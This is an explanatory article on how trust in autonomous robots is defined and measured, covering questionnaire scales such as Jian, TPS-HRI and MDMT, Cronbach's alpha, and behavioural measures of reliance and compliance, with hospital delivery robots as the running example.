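# Trust metrics for autonomous robots: how they are defined, measured and compared

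## Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and safety

A trust metric is a number or a grade that expresses trust in a machine. Metrics for autonomous robots, which choose their own actions without a person steering them, come from two largely separate lines of work. Psychologists and human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, measure what the people around a robot think of it and what they let it do. Engineers measure the robot itself, for instance how often it fails or how well it resists an attacker. Both groups call the result "trust", so readers can easily mistake one kind of result for the other.

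Hospital delivery robots make the difference easier to see. Aethon's TUG and Diligent Robotics' Moxi already carry medicines around hospitals, and Moxi also carries supplies and laboratory samples. For *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (2026), an engineering researcher watched nurses at a New England medical centre for 53 hours. The study lists 78 barriers to introducing robots and other technology, and concludes that robots currently suit auxiliary and background jobs best, a category that includes fetching and carrying.

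Suppose a nurse must get a blood sample to the laboratory and could send it by robot. Her trust is her attitude towards the robot. Reliance is behaviour, such as putting the sample in the robot's drawer instead of walking down with it herself. (Compliance, a closely related behaviour, means doing what the robot signals or recommends, such as stepping aside when it beeps.) Trustworthiness is whether the robot deserves her confidence, given how often it loses its way. *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?*, a review of robots in hospitals, also treats trust as a property of the user and trustworthiness as a property of the robot. Safety concerns outcomes, such as whether anyone is injured along the way, which depend on the robot, the people and the corridor together.

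Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and safety do not always go together. A nurse who distrusts the robot may still use it because nobody else is free to go, while one who trusts it completely may walk because the laboratory is next door. A record with no injuries may mean that the robot is safe, that staff keep out of its way, or that it has not been used all year.

Attitudes can also differ when the machine is the same. In 2008 Mutlu and Forlizzi published a study of one autonomous delivery robot in two kinds of hospital unit. According to the summary in *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care*, staff on the acute internal medicine ward barely tolerated the robot because it interrupted their work. Staff on the post-natal unit saw it as a useful and necessary colleague. Boinot, in *A robot as a co-worker?*, attributes the difference to conditions on the post-natal unit, which had fewer emergencies,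 less multitasking, and a maintenance worker who was always there to load the linen. The study concerned acceptance in general rather than trust specifically, but it shows why nobody can infer the staff's view of a robot from its specifications alone.

### What trust means

Researchers have not settled on one definition of trust. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in Human–Robot Interaction (HRI)* (2025), a systematic review of 34 articles, found that ten do not define trust and about as many propose their own definition. Many of these new definitions draw on the one in Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), which six other articles adopt. Two adopt the definition in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995).

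Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. A person is vulnerable when they have something to lose. For example, if a hospital robot misplaces a patient's sample, the patient has to have another one drawn and the nurse has to explain why. If the nurse doesn't depend on the robot for anything, the question of trust doesn't arise.

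Lee and See place this attitude in a chain that they take from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In their account, trust therefore guides reliance but does not fully determine it. The nurse believes that the robot arrived on time all last week, so she comes to trust it and intends to send the next sample with it. She may still not send it if her workload gets in the way, if she lacks the time to set the robot going, if the effort outweighs the benefit, or if she is confident that she could do the job better herself.

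It is therefore risky to infer how people feel about a machine from what they do. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that two people can both choose to rely on a machine when only one of them thinks highly of it. The evidence on how closely stated trust is related to behaviour is mixed. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one study that found a strong relationship and others that found wide gaps. In one of these, people answered comprehension questions with the help of a chatbot, and what they said about trusting it differed so much from how they used it that the researchers coined the term "trust reliance paradox".

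Mayer and colleagues, writing about managers and co-workers rather than machines, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. This willingness is an intention, which comes one step later in the chain than the attitude Lee and See call trust, and many questionnaires mix the two. It is still distinct from the act, because a person can be willing to take a risk without taking it.

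Their paper is most useful for distinguishing trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any foul play, which removes the risk and therefore the need for trust. Likewise, a nurse may send drugs by robot only because the drawer locks and a supervisor checks the log. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but that makes people unwilling to bring him bad news. Similarly, staff may be able to predict that a robot will jam at the same lift every afternoon without trusting it to make the delivery.

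Mayer and colleagues trace trust to three perceived qualities in the other party. Ability is competence in a particular domain, so someone may deserve trust with figures but not with customers. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, aside from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles which that person finds acceptable. The three can vary separately, and a serious lack of any one can undermine trust. People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which matters most before they know anything about the other party. This account concerns *perceived* trustworthiness, whereas an engineer tries to establish the robot's actual trustworthiness, which does not depend on what the ward staff think of it.

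The concept of ability applies easily to robots. Benevolence is harder to apply, and Lee and See recast the scheme for machines as performance (what the machine does and how dependably), process (whether its way of working suits the situation) and purpose (whether people are using it as its designers intended). Some sociologists think trust between people can't be adapted to machines at all. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) set out this case in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*. Trust between people is mutual, creates obligations and can be betrayed. Betrayal requires self-interest and an intention to harm, so a robot can disappoint people but not betray them. On this view, people merely rely on robots, and a researcher who claims to measure trust in one has made a category error.

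The objection is serious for questionnaires about a robot's sincerity or goodwill. It is weaker against Lee and See's definition, which requires only a goal, an uncertain outcome and something to lose. Wacquez and colleagues also grant that people often hold robots to social expectations, and that a breach can upset them much as a person's breach would. They look for common ground in a broader idea of trust as a practical, unreflective way of engaging with things. They also remark that organisations design, build and deploy robots, yet researchers who study social robots almost entirely ignore whether staff trust those organisations. This point may matter more for a hospital, where a nurse who says that she trusts the robot may be thinking of the technician who maintains it.

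### Will it work, and will it behave?

Law and Scheutz (2019), in *Trust*, reviewed 33 experimental papers on robots from 2018 and 2019 and divided trust into two categories. Performance-based trust is confidence that the robot is capable and reliable at its task without human supervision. Relation-based trust is confidence that the robot is a sincere and ethical social agent that knows the norms of its setting. People might give a robot with only performance-based trust a critical factory job away from people, and might let one with only relation-based trust keep nursing-home residents company but not sort their pills. The delivery robot needs some of both, because staff want it to deliver the sample, give way to a patient on a trolley and keep its camera recordings private.

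Law and Scheutz found that researchers often conflate performance-based and relation-based trust. One team described trust as what people need to rely on social robots for physical or even emotional support, but measured it by whether participants took a robot's advice on what to put in a drink for an alien. Only one study in the survey had a purely relation-based measure that did not rely on self-reports. In that study, a robot asked participants for an embarrassing personal story and the login details for a website, and the researchers recorded how much they were willing to share.

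Law and Scheutz propose that a statement about trust should specify five things: who trusts, whom or what they trust, to do what, in which context, and at what time. "The nurses trust the robot" specifies only the first two. A researcher could test a more specific statement, such as "The night nurses trust the robot to take blood samples to the laboratory by the main corridor."

### Trust that fits the machine

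A person can trust a machine too much or too little, and calibration is the match between that trust and what the machine can do. In overtrust, trust exceeds the machine's capability, and people tend to misuse the machine. Lee and See give the case of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, trust falls short of capability, and people leave a useful machine unused. Their example is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

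A nurse on the ward overtrusts the delivery robot if she stops checking whether urgent samples have arrived even though it regularly gets stuck. If the robot almost never fails but she still carries every sample down herself for fear that it will, she undertrusts it.

Calibration involves more than whether trust is too high or too low. Lee and See use "resolution" for how closely differences in trust match differences in capability. Resolution is low if a software update turns a poor robot into an excellent one and the nurse's opinion of it barely changes. Specificity is how far her trust depends on the particular function and time. She might trust the robot with linen but not with controlled drugs, or during the day except in the crowded hour when visitors arrive.

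Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, criticise some researchers for still aiming to maximise trust whatever the technology. They also argue that people calibrate their trust through the range of situations they have encountered, and that distance travelled is a poor measure of experience. Their argument concerns drivers, but it also applies to people who work with robots. In one hospital pilot, a Moxi robot reportedly covered 298 miles. If most of those miles were along the same few corridors, staff may have little idea what the robot does when a bed blocks its way.

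Judging whether trust is calibrated requires measuring both the person's attitude toward the robot and the robot's failure rate, which are difficult to put on the same scale.

### What makes a measure good

When "reliability" describes a measure of trust rather than a robot, it means that the measure gives consistent results, not that it seldom fails. If a nurse rates her trust in the delivery robot on Monday and again on Wednesday, and has not seen it in between, the two scores should be close. If the robot lost a sample on Tuesday, however, a good measure should give a different score. Researchers also check whether the items on one questionnaire agree with each other, and express both kinds of consistency as a number with a maximum of 1. Rotter's Interpersonal Trust Scale, a questionnaire about trust in other people, scores 0.76 for agreement among its items and 0.56 for agreement between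 two sittings seven months apart.

A questionnaire can give consistent results without measuring trust. It must also have construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. Suppose the hospital surveys its nurses on how satisfied they are with the robot's delivery times and reports the result as "trust". The answers may be consistent, but a nurse who is satisfied with how quickly the robot delivers linen may still refuse to send blood with it.

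Published scales have a subtler form of this problem. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two established questionnaires that emphasise different things. One focuses on judgements of performance, with items such as the percentage of time the robot was reliable, and the other on feelings during the encounter, such as unease at the way the robot moved. Both were still highly consistent in a small pilot, with the second reaching 0.95. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) examined the trust questionnaire that researchers use most often with AI, published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000. The answers fell into two groups, one for trust and one for distrust. If trust and distrust really are separate, a single total mixes them, and a low trust score is not the same as active suspicion.

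Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts an outcome that matters. For the delivery robot, these outcomes might be lost samples, collisions in the corridor or injuries to staff. A hospital that wants to use trust scores to decide where the robot may run needs evidence that the scores predict such events, but injuries may be too rare to provide that evidence quickly. It is also unclear whether higher trust would mean fewer accidents, since high trust in a poor robot could well be associated with more.

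Lee and See describe an experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) used a complacency scale, which measures a person's general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on complacency detected 53.4% of its failures and those who scored low detected only 18.7%, although one would expect complacent people to miss more. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using, but they present this as a guess that needs testing.

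Evidence on hospital staff's trust in robots is still thin. Müller, Islertas and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing trust in healthcare robotics*, searched for studies from 2015 to 2025 that measured medical staff's trust while they interacted with a robot. Three qualified, and each used its own questionnaire. In one, at an Estonian nursing care clinic, 11 of 20 staff who responded (55%) rated a robot as trustworthy beforehand, and 3 of 5 (60%) did so after two weeks with it. It would be unwise to conclude anything from so few responses.

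### Two families under one name

A paper's title often doesn't make clear which kind of metric the paper contains. In *A Survey on Trust Metrics for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, DiLuoffo and Michalson (2021) focus on security. They want a score that covers the whole system: its hardware, its software, the robustness of its AI and its suppliers. None of these describes a user. Such scores generally combine weighted features of a machine. Oddly, the survey borrows a definition of trust as a "firm belief" in an entity's competence to act as expected, although its metrics describe the machine rather than anyone who might hold that belief.

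Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, describe a self-report instrument. The title uses the word "trust", while the abstract describes a measure of "perceived trustworthiness", which is a person's opinion of the robot rather than a property of the robot itself. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, distinguish judgements of trustworthiness from trust attitudes and trusting behaviours, all of which describe the person.

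*Computational Trust in Robotics*, by Semeraro, Romeo and colleagues, also uses the term "computational trust" in a rarer sense, to include mathematical models of how far a robot should trust its user. For any of these papers, the raw data are a better guide than the title to whether the paper measures people or the machine. Questionnaire answers and records of who took over from the robot describe people, while failure counts and lists of security features describe the machine.

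## Questionnaires that ask people how far they trust a robot

A trust questionnaire, or scale, is a set of statements or words, called items, that people rate, together with a rule for turning the ratings into a score. If a hospital asks its nurses only how much they trust the delivery robot, one nurse may be thinking of breakdowns and another of the robot's camera. Several carefully chosen items make it easier to see what people are judging.

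### How researchers build a scale

In *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, a review of trust questionnaires for automation, Razin and Feigh (2023) advise researchers to first define clearly what they want to measure and check the definition against earlier work and with experts. The researchers then collect more items than they need, from dictionaries, older questionnaires or interviews, and ask experts which to remove.

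Next, a large group of people rates a robot on the remaining items. Factor analysis, a statistical method, then finds groups of items whose ratings tend to rise and fall together. For example, if nurses who call the delivery robot "reliable" usually also call it "consistent", but their ratings of how "kind" it is vary independently, the analysis would put "reliable" and "consistent" on one factor and "kind" on another. Researchers usually drop items that fit no factor well or that fit several at once. They should then repeat the analysis with new people, because the first grouping may be partly due to chance.

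Finally, the researchers check the scale's consistency and validity, for instance by seeing whether scores fall when the robot starts to fail.

The HRI Scale Database, a George Mason University website on human–robot interaction (HRI), rates published scales against a 13-point checklist of steps for developing a scale. One point requires ten participants for every item in the initial pool, so a pool of 100 items needs 1,000 people. A scale's rating is the share of points that its paper meets. A low rating can mean that the researchers skipped a step, or only that they described it somewhere else.

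### The Jian scale

Jian, Bisantz and Drury designed their scale, published in 2000, for automated systems in general. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US Air Force, describes how they made it. Earlier questionnaires were based on their designers' theories of trust, and the team wanted to derive the items from data instead.

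Seven graduate students of linguistics or English first judged which words had to do with trust. Then 120 people rated 96 words for how closely each was related to trust or distrust. Some thought about trust in automated systems, some about trust between people and some about trust in general. Finally, 30 people rated how similar 30 of the words were to each other, judging all 435 possible pairs. The team sorted the words into 12 groups by similarity and wrote one statement for each group, without anyone using a machine at any stage.

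People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five statements are negative and the other seven are positive. To obtain a single trust score, as Kohn and colleagues note, researchers have to reverse the negative ratings. On this scale that means subtracting each one from 8, so that a 1 for "deceptive" counts as a 7 for trust. An invented example shows how a nurse might rate the delivery robot:

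| Statement, shortened | Her rating | Rating that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 1 | 7 |
| Underhanded | 1 | 7 |
| I am suspicious of it | 2 | 6 |
| I am wary of it | 4 | 4 |
| Harmful outcome | 2 | 6 |
| I am confident in it | 5 | 5 |
| Provides security | 4 | 4 |
| Has integrity | 4 | 4 |
| Dependable | 6 | 6 |
| Reliable | 6 | 6 |
| I can trust it | 5 | 5 |
| I am familiar with it | 3 | 3 |

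After the reversal, the ratings add up to 63, and dividing by 12 gives a trust score of 5.25. A researcher who forgot the reversal would get 3.58 and might conclude that the nurse has doubts about the robot. If she gets to know the robot well and changes her answer to the last item from 3 to 7, her score rises to 5.58 even if her opinion of the robot stays the same.

Researchers can also report trust and distrust separately. This nurse averages 4.71 on the positive items and 2 on the negative ones, so she is fairly trusting and hardly suspicious. A colleague who averages 6.14 on the positive items and 4 on the negative ones is both more trusting and more suspicious, but she would get the same overall score of 5.25.

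The argument for a single total comes from the study with 120 people. The closer they placed a word to trust, the further they placed it from distrust, with a correlation of −0.95 for automated systems (−1 would be a perfect opposition). Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites. But the study measured how people understood words, while a trust score measures how someone views a particular machine. A nurse can know that "confident" and "wary" are opposites and still feel both about a robot that never loses a sample but sometimes blocks the fire door. This may be why Scharowski and colleagues found that trust and distrust answers formed separate groups when people rated actual AI.

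The trust scale by Jian and colleagues scores 46% in the HRI Scale Database. The database's reviewers object that the team did not explain how it turned the words it tested into the statements it published, and that it reported no test of reliability or validity. Jian and colleagues themselves called the scale "proposed". They suggested validating it by making an automated system perform worse and checking whether people both relied on the system less and gave it lower ratings.

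The scale also lacks a definition of trust, and it asks about "the system" without mentioning a task.

### Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI

Kristin Schaefer developed the Trust Perception Scale-HRI (TPS-HRI) specifically for robots and published it in 2016. Schaefer started with more than 150 items, cut them to 40 using statistics and expert judgement, and then ran two experiments to validate the scale.

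People estimate what percentage of the time the robot will, for example, be "dependable", "malfunction" or "tell the truth". Researchers reverse the negative items by subtracting the answer from 100, so an answer of 10% for "malfunction" counts as 90, and then average all the items into a score between 0 and 100. Because the questions are about what the robot will do, people can answer them both before and after they meet it. Kohn and colleagues point out that Schaefer intended this, and that few other scales allow it.

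The score averages items as different as how often the robot follows directions and how often it is friendly, so a score of 80 does not mean that the robot works 80% of the time, or that the nurse thinks it does. Some of the 40 items hardly make sense as frequencies. It is hard to imagine a nurse deciding that the delivery robot is "conscious" 30% of the time. Other items, such as whether the robot can tell friend from foe, reflect the scale's military background.

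Experts selected 14 items for a shorter form. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) could identify only 11 of them in Schaefer's chapter, so two teams that both report using the short form may not have asked the same questions. Those 11 include whether the robot is dependable, follows directions and gives appropriate information. They omit the long form's questions about whether the robot tells the truth and protects people, so a robot that delivered every sample on time while secretly filming patients could score well.

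Neither form includes a question about what the person stands to lose or would be willing to leave to the robot. The scale scores 31% in the database, partly because the reviewers found no definition of trust, no factor analysis and no figure for consistency in the chapter.

### The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust

Malle and Ullman began work on the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) in 2017. They thought many existing scales took too long to fill in, lacked a theory of trust, or came from research on people or automation rather than robots. They expected to find two kinds of trust: trust that an agent can complete a task and trust that it won't put people at risk. But when participants placed 62 words on a line between the two, the answers formed four groups.

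The first version of the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT; Ullman and Malle, 2019) has 16 items, four each for the dimensions Reliable, Capable, Ethical and Sincere. The items are single words or short phrases, such as "predictable", "skilled" and "has integrity". People rate how well each item describes the robot from 0 ("not at all") to 7 ("very"), or tick "Does Not Fit".

For the second version, 92 people sorted 41 words into two to six groups of their own and named each group. Most (74%) made at least four groups, and the group names suggested a fifth dimension, benevolence. The new version has 20 items, which *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists in full. Its five dimensions are Reliable and Competent, which make up performance trust, and Ethical, Transparent and Benevolent, which make up moral trust.

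Each dimension's score is the average of its items, and "Does Not Fit" counts as a missing answer. If a nurse gives the robot 6 for "reliable", 5 for "predictable" and 6 for "dependable" but ticks "Does Not Fit" for "consistent", her Reliable score is 17 divided by 3, or 5.7. If she ticks it for all four benevolence words, she has no Benevolent score, rather than a score of 0. No item needs reversing because all of them are positive, but this also means that someone who gives high ratings out of habit will look trusting.

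People may not use all five dimensions when they judge a robot. Malle and Ullman report that the scores often correlate above 0.5, and that analyses of people's ratings usually find only two factors, performance and morality. But in the final study of Ullman's dissertation, *Developing a Multi-Dimensional Model and Measure of Human-Robot Trust*, information about an agent's kindness changed its Benevolent score more than its other scores.

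The distinction between performance trust and moral trust has better support. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), researchers had a small humanoid robot deliberately breach participants' trust. Moral trust fell significantly but performance trust did not, a difference that a single total score would have hidden. The experiment had usable data from only 14 participants, though, so it can't rule out that performance trust fell too.

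According to the HRI Scale Database, Malle and Ullman define trust as accepting vulnerability because of what one expects of the other party. Their questionnaire items measure those expectations but not the vulnerability. They also acknowledge that a researcher who knows exactly which task matters may need only one question instead of a long list of qualities, such as whether a nurse trusts the robot to take blood to the laboratory.

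The database's ratings of the two versions depend heavily on where researchers published the details. The first version gets 62%. The second gets only 23%, despite an extra sorting study, because most of its development is described in the dissertation rather than in the short paper about it.

### Cronbach's alpha

The usual figure for the consistency of a scale is Cronbach's alpha. Imagine splitting a questionnaire's items into two halves and checking how closely people's scores on one half match their scores on the other. Alpha is the average result over all the possible ways of splitting them. If all items count equally, it depends on only two things, the number of items (k) and the average correlation between them (r):

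alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Razin and Feigh say that alpha should exceed 0.7 for an experimental scale and 0.8 for an established one, but stay below 0.95, or even below 0.9. An upper limit makes sense because the formula allows two ways to raise alpha without improving the questionnaire.

Adding items to a questionnaire raises its Cronbach's alpha, even if the items are no more closely related. With an average correlation of 0.3 between items, four items give an alpha of 0.63, 14 give 0.86 and 40 give 0.94. Asking the same thing repeatedly also raises alpha, so four items that correlate at 0.8 reach 0.94 as well. A nurse who has rated how "reliable" a robot is will probably give the same number for "dependable", so the second answer adds little. The questionnaire may still contain nothing about whether the robot keeps patients' details private.

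Razin and Feigh suggest that the average correlation between items should be from 0.15 to 0.50. Ullman and Malle report an alpha of 0.92 for the four Reliable items in their first version, which by the formula implies an average correlation of about 0.74. These items are close to synonyms, so together they provide much less information than their number suggests. This is tolerable if the aim is one steady score for perceived reliability, since asking several similar questions evens out careless answers.

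Alpha also assumes that all the items measure one thing and that no answers are missing. Trust scales often break these assumptions. It is doubtful that the 12 Jian items all measure one thing, and the MDMT gives people the option to leave some items out. Razin and Feigh recommend a related figure, McDonald's omega, which needs fewer assumptions, but they say trust researchers seldom use it.

### Where the scores can mislead

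The order and wording of items can influence the answers. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues tested the Jian scale for bias in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* and found that it is skewed towards positive ratings. The five negative statements at the start are a plausible cause, since people who have just declined to call a machine deceptive and harmful may feel committed to a good opinion of it, but the skew alone doesn't prove this. Whatever the cause, a score above the midpoint of 4 is weak evidence that people trust a machine. For the MDMT, Ullman and Malle advise mixing the items so that words from the same dimension are not grouped together.

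Some questionnaire items make no sense for some robots. Two nurses may both think that kindness has nothing to do with a delivery robot, but if the form requires a number, one may choose 0 and the other the middle of the scale, so their scores differ although they agree. Malle and Ullman found that people given a "Does Not Fit" option chose it more often for simpler robots, especially for the moral items.

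Letting people skip items can make the averages for different robots hard to compare. If half the nurses skip the moral items for the delivery robot and nobody skips them for a talking companion robot, the two averages come from different kinds of people. Researchers should report how many people skipped each item. *Mortal vs. Machine* presents a newer two-factor model that leaves out benevolence, on the grounds that current robots can't have real goodwill and that many people don't answer such questions.

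The scales may also not work well with robots that people actually meet. To test the MDMT, researchers asked participants for ratings after they read a sentence about a robot's behaviour, and again after they received new information. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) argues that a scale validated in this way, or as the TPS-HRI was, may not be reliable in real interactions.

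Most researchers give the questionnaire only once, after the task, and Kohn and colleagues warn that people may by then misremember what they felt. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues instead gave 30 people the 14-item TPS-HRI four times during each of two tasks with a four-legged robot (*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, 2025). The robot fetched bricks for a wall in one task and counted stock in the other. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell sharply when it failed. After the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance, people regained 44% of the lost trust in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task.

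A single score at the end could not have distinguished a participant who never lost trust from one who lost it and partly recovered it. As trust recovered, ratings of the robot's communication improved most and ratings of its competence recovered only partly, which seems reasonable after an apology. Repeated questionnaires interrupt the work, and people may start to answer automatically. Malle and Ullman use a 10-item form of the MDMT when they measure trust repeatedly.

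### A scale adapted in 2026

Researchers often change a published scale to fit their robot. In *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau had 29 people solve a mystery about a missing laboratory robot with the help of Misty II, a small talking robot. One version of Misty offered encouragement and advice when people seemed stuck, while the other gave little help unless asked.

Heron and Lau measured trust afterwards with 12 items they labelled TPS-HRI and nine from a scale for industrial robots. They put the TPS-HRI questions into the past tense and changed "unresponsive" to "responsive". Two of the 12 items, on whether the robot was "trustworthy" and whether it answered the questions asked, are not among Schaefer's 40. The changes are sensible, since people solving a puzzle with Misty cannot judge how well it protects classified information. But all 12 items are now positive,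 and their score cannot be compared with one from the original scale.

Heron and Lau found an alpha of 0.89 for the adapted TPS-HRI items. This supports the consistency of the new set, at least among the 29 people tested, but can't show that it measures the same thing as the old one. The alpha of 0.95 for the nine industrial items implies an average correlation of about 0.68 between items and suggests that some of the questions were redundant.

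In the 24 sessions in which the robot understood speech well enough, the encouraging version scored 77 out of 100 on the adapted TPS-HRI and the other version scored 59. Average accuracy on the tasks was 66% with the encouraging version and 60% with the other, a gap that could easily be chance. Some of the extra trust may have been deserved, because the encouraging version gave helpful guidance in 84% of exchanges, compared with 68% for the other. In the one puzzle that people could not solve without the robot, 9 of 14 succeeded with the encouraging version and 3 of 10 with the other. The pilot is too small to show how far people were rating the robot's manner rather than its usefulness.

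The result also depends on which sessions are included. When Heron and Lau included all 29, the estimated effect on the TPS-HRI score fell from about 13 points to 7, and the margin of uncertainty included zero. They add that people answered these items with a slider on a laptop touchpad, which may have made the answers less precise.

### Trust scores and attachment

*What Are We Measuring?* (Khan, 2026) criticises researchers who study long-term relationships with robots for often taking a rising trust score as evidence that people are growing close to the robot. The instruments they use include the Jian scale, the TPS-HRI and the MDMT. Khan calls this a category error because trust is a judgement about whether a robot will perform, which one bad failure can change quickly. A bond builds up slowly over many good encounters and shows in comfort when the robot is near and distress when it is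 gone.

Trust in a robot and a bond with it can each exist without the other. People trust a robot vacuum cleaner without being attached to it. Care-home residents become upset when staff take away PARO, a robotic seal, although it performs no task they could trust it to do. Khan therefore proposes scoring trust and bonding separately, which gives four kinds of relationship: "avoidance" (both low), "functional" (high trust, weak bond), "dependence" (strong bond, low trust) and "symbiosis" (both high).

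The basic distinction between trust and bonding is convincing, and the examples of the vacuum cleaner and the seal almost establish it on their own. Khan's stronger claim, that the two are independent dimensions, is still a hypothesis. The paper contains no new data, and Khan knows of no long-term study that has recorded both a validated trust score and physical signs of bonding. Khan also argues that a bond reduces how much a failure damages trust. If so, trust and bonding are not independent, even though they are distinct.

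Khan's examples of "dependence" are the weakest part. In one study, 18 of 19 families still had a reading robot four years after their children began using it, though the children had outgrown it. Outgrowing a robot doesn't mean distrusting it, and the robot may still have read as well as before. Khan's more worrying case is an older person who is so attached to a failing robot that they accept its reminders without question. Khan classes this as low trust, but by Lee and See's definition the person trusts the robot a great deal and the robot's trustworthiness is low. This person might well score high on a trust questionnaire, and the right name for the problem would be overtrust, with attachment as a possible cause.

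Existing scales are also less focused on performance than Khan's account of trust implies. The Jian scale's item "The system is reliable" is based on a group of words that includes "love" and "friendship". The long TPS-HRI has items on whether the robot is friendly and pleasant, and the MDMT has "kind". An older questionnaire by Madsen and Gregor, described by Kohn and colleagues, counts personal attachment as one of five parts of trust. A trust score may therefore partly reflect attachment, to an unknown degree. This is another reason not to use it to measure bonding, and it also makes the score harder to interpret as a measure of trust. A care home that wants to know whether residents would miss a robot should ask them directly, or watch what they do when it is taken away for repair.

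## Measures taken from what people do with a robot

Researchers can also record what people do with a robot, such as how often they send it on an errand or take over its controls. Unlike a questionnaire, this doesn't interrupt the work or require people to remember how they felt. The main difficulty is working out why people did what they did. Measuring behaviour is still less common than using questionnaires. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* (Gul, Turner and Fuentes, 2025) reviewed studies of older adults from 2013 to 2024 and found that most relied on questionnaires, interviews and surveys, usually in a laboratory.

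### The main measures

Most behavioural measures are rates. They need a count of what people did and a count of how often they could have done it.

| Measure | Formula | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Time the robot is in charge ÷ time it could be in charge | When control changes hands, and when the robot is available |
| Compliance | Recommendations followed ÷ recommendations made | Each recommendation and what the person does next |
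| Delegation | Tasks given to the robot ÷ tasks the person could give it | Each task, the options and the choice |
| Intervention (takeover) | Takeovers ÷ hours or tasks the robot works | The time of each takeover and what the robot was doing |
| Response time | Total delay ÷ number of events | The time of each event and of the person's reaction |
| Checking (monitoring) | Checks made ÷ chances to check | Each look at the camera feed, phone call or walk down the corridor |

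The denominator of each fraction is easy to get wrong. If a nurse has 20 blood samples to send and gives the delivery robot 14, her delegation rate seems to be 0.70. But if the robot was charging when four of the other six had to go, she could have given it only 16, and her rate is 0.88.

Compliance has a similar problem. If the robot recommends a lift that the nurse was already walking towards, she has agreed with it but not necessarily followed it. Kohn and colleagues note that some researchers therefore ask people for their own choice first, and count compliance only when the machine recommends something different.

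Researchers can interpret a long response time in two opposite ways. They usually infer doubt when someone takes a long time to decide whether to accept a robot's advice, but they may infer too much trust when someone reacts slowly to a robot failing at its own job, because the person wasn't ready to step in. The evidence for the second interpretation is mixed, and Kohn and colleagues cite researchers who advise caution.

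Checking is usually a sign of distrust, but how often people check also depends on the effort it takes. In one experiment that Kohn and colleagues describe, each check took participants 30 seconds. A simple choice between "robot" and "myself" can mislead because people who would use the robot but check its work have to be counted as either trusting or distrusting it. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), a study of AI assistance rather than robots, gave people a third option of using the AI but verifying its work. They chose it in 230 of 392 trials, rejected the AI in 114 and delegated fully in 48.

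Averages also omit the order of events. A nurse who follows four of five recommendations has a compliance rate of 0.8. She may have refused the first and then come to trust the robot, or followed the first four and refused the fifth after the fourth went wrong.

### Why false alarms and misses have different effects

The distinction between reliance and compliance comes largely from research on alarms, which gives reliance a narrower meaning. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to act when an alert sounds, and reliance as the tendency not to act while there is no alert. If the delivery robot calls the ward when it gets stuck, a nurse complies when she goes to help after a call, and relies on the robot when she carries on with other work while it is silent.

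A false alarm is a call when nothing is wrong, and a miss is silence when the robot is stuck. False alarms should reduce compliance because they make the calls less informative, while misses should reduce reliance because they make the silence less informative. In theory, neither mistake should affect the other behaviour.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep up with a moving target while watching for failures on a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge showed a failure in half of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each. One group had no help, and the others had an automated aid that announced failures aloud.

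One aid was perfect. Another never missed a failure but gave 32 false alarms, so only 40 of its 72 alerts (56%) were correct, though it was always right when it stayed silent. The third gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures, so all eight of its alerts were correct, but it was right only 56% of the time when it stayed silent. The students knew in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

| | Perfect aid | False alarms | Misses |
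|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a correct alert | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreed with a false alarm | – | 35% | – |
| Agreed with a correct silence | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Agreed with a wrong silence | – | – | 5% |
| Time to respond to a real failure after an alert | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

As the theory predicts, when the aid missed failures, students stopped relying on its silence but still responded to its alerts at once. They found nearly all the failures that the aid missed. False alarms reduced compliance, as expected. Students took about four times as long to respond to a correct alert as they did with the perfect aid, apparently because they checked the gauge first.

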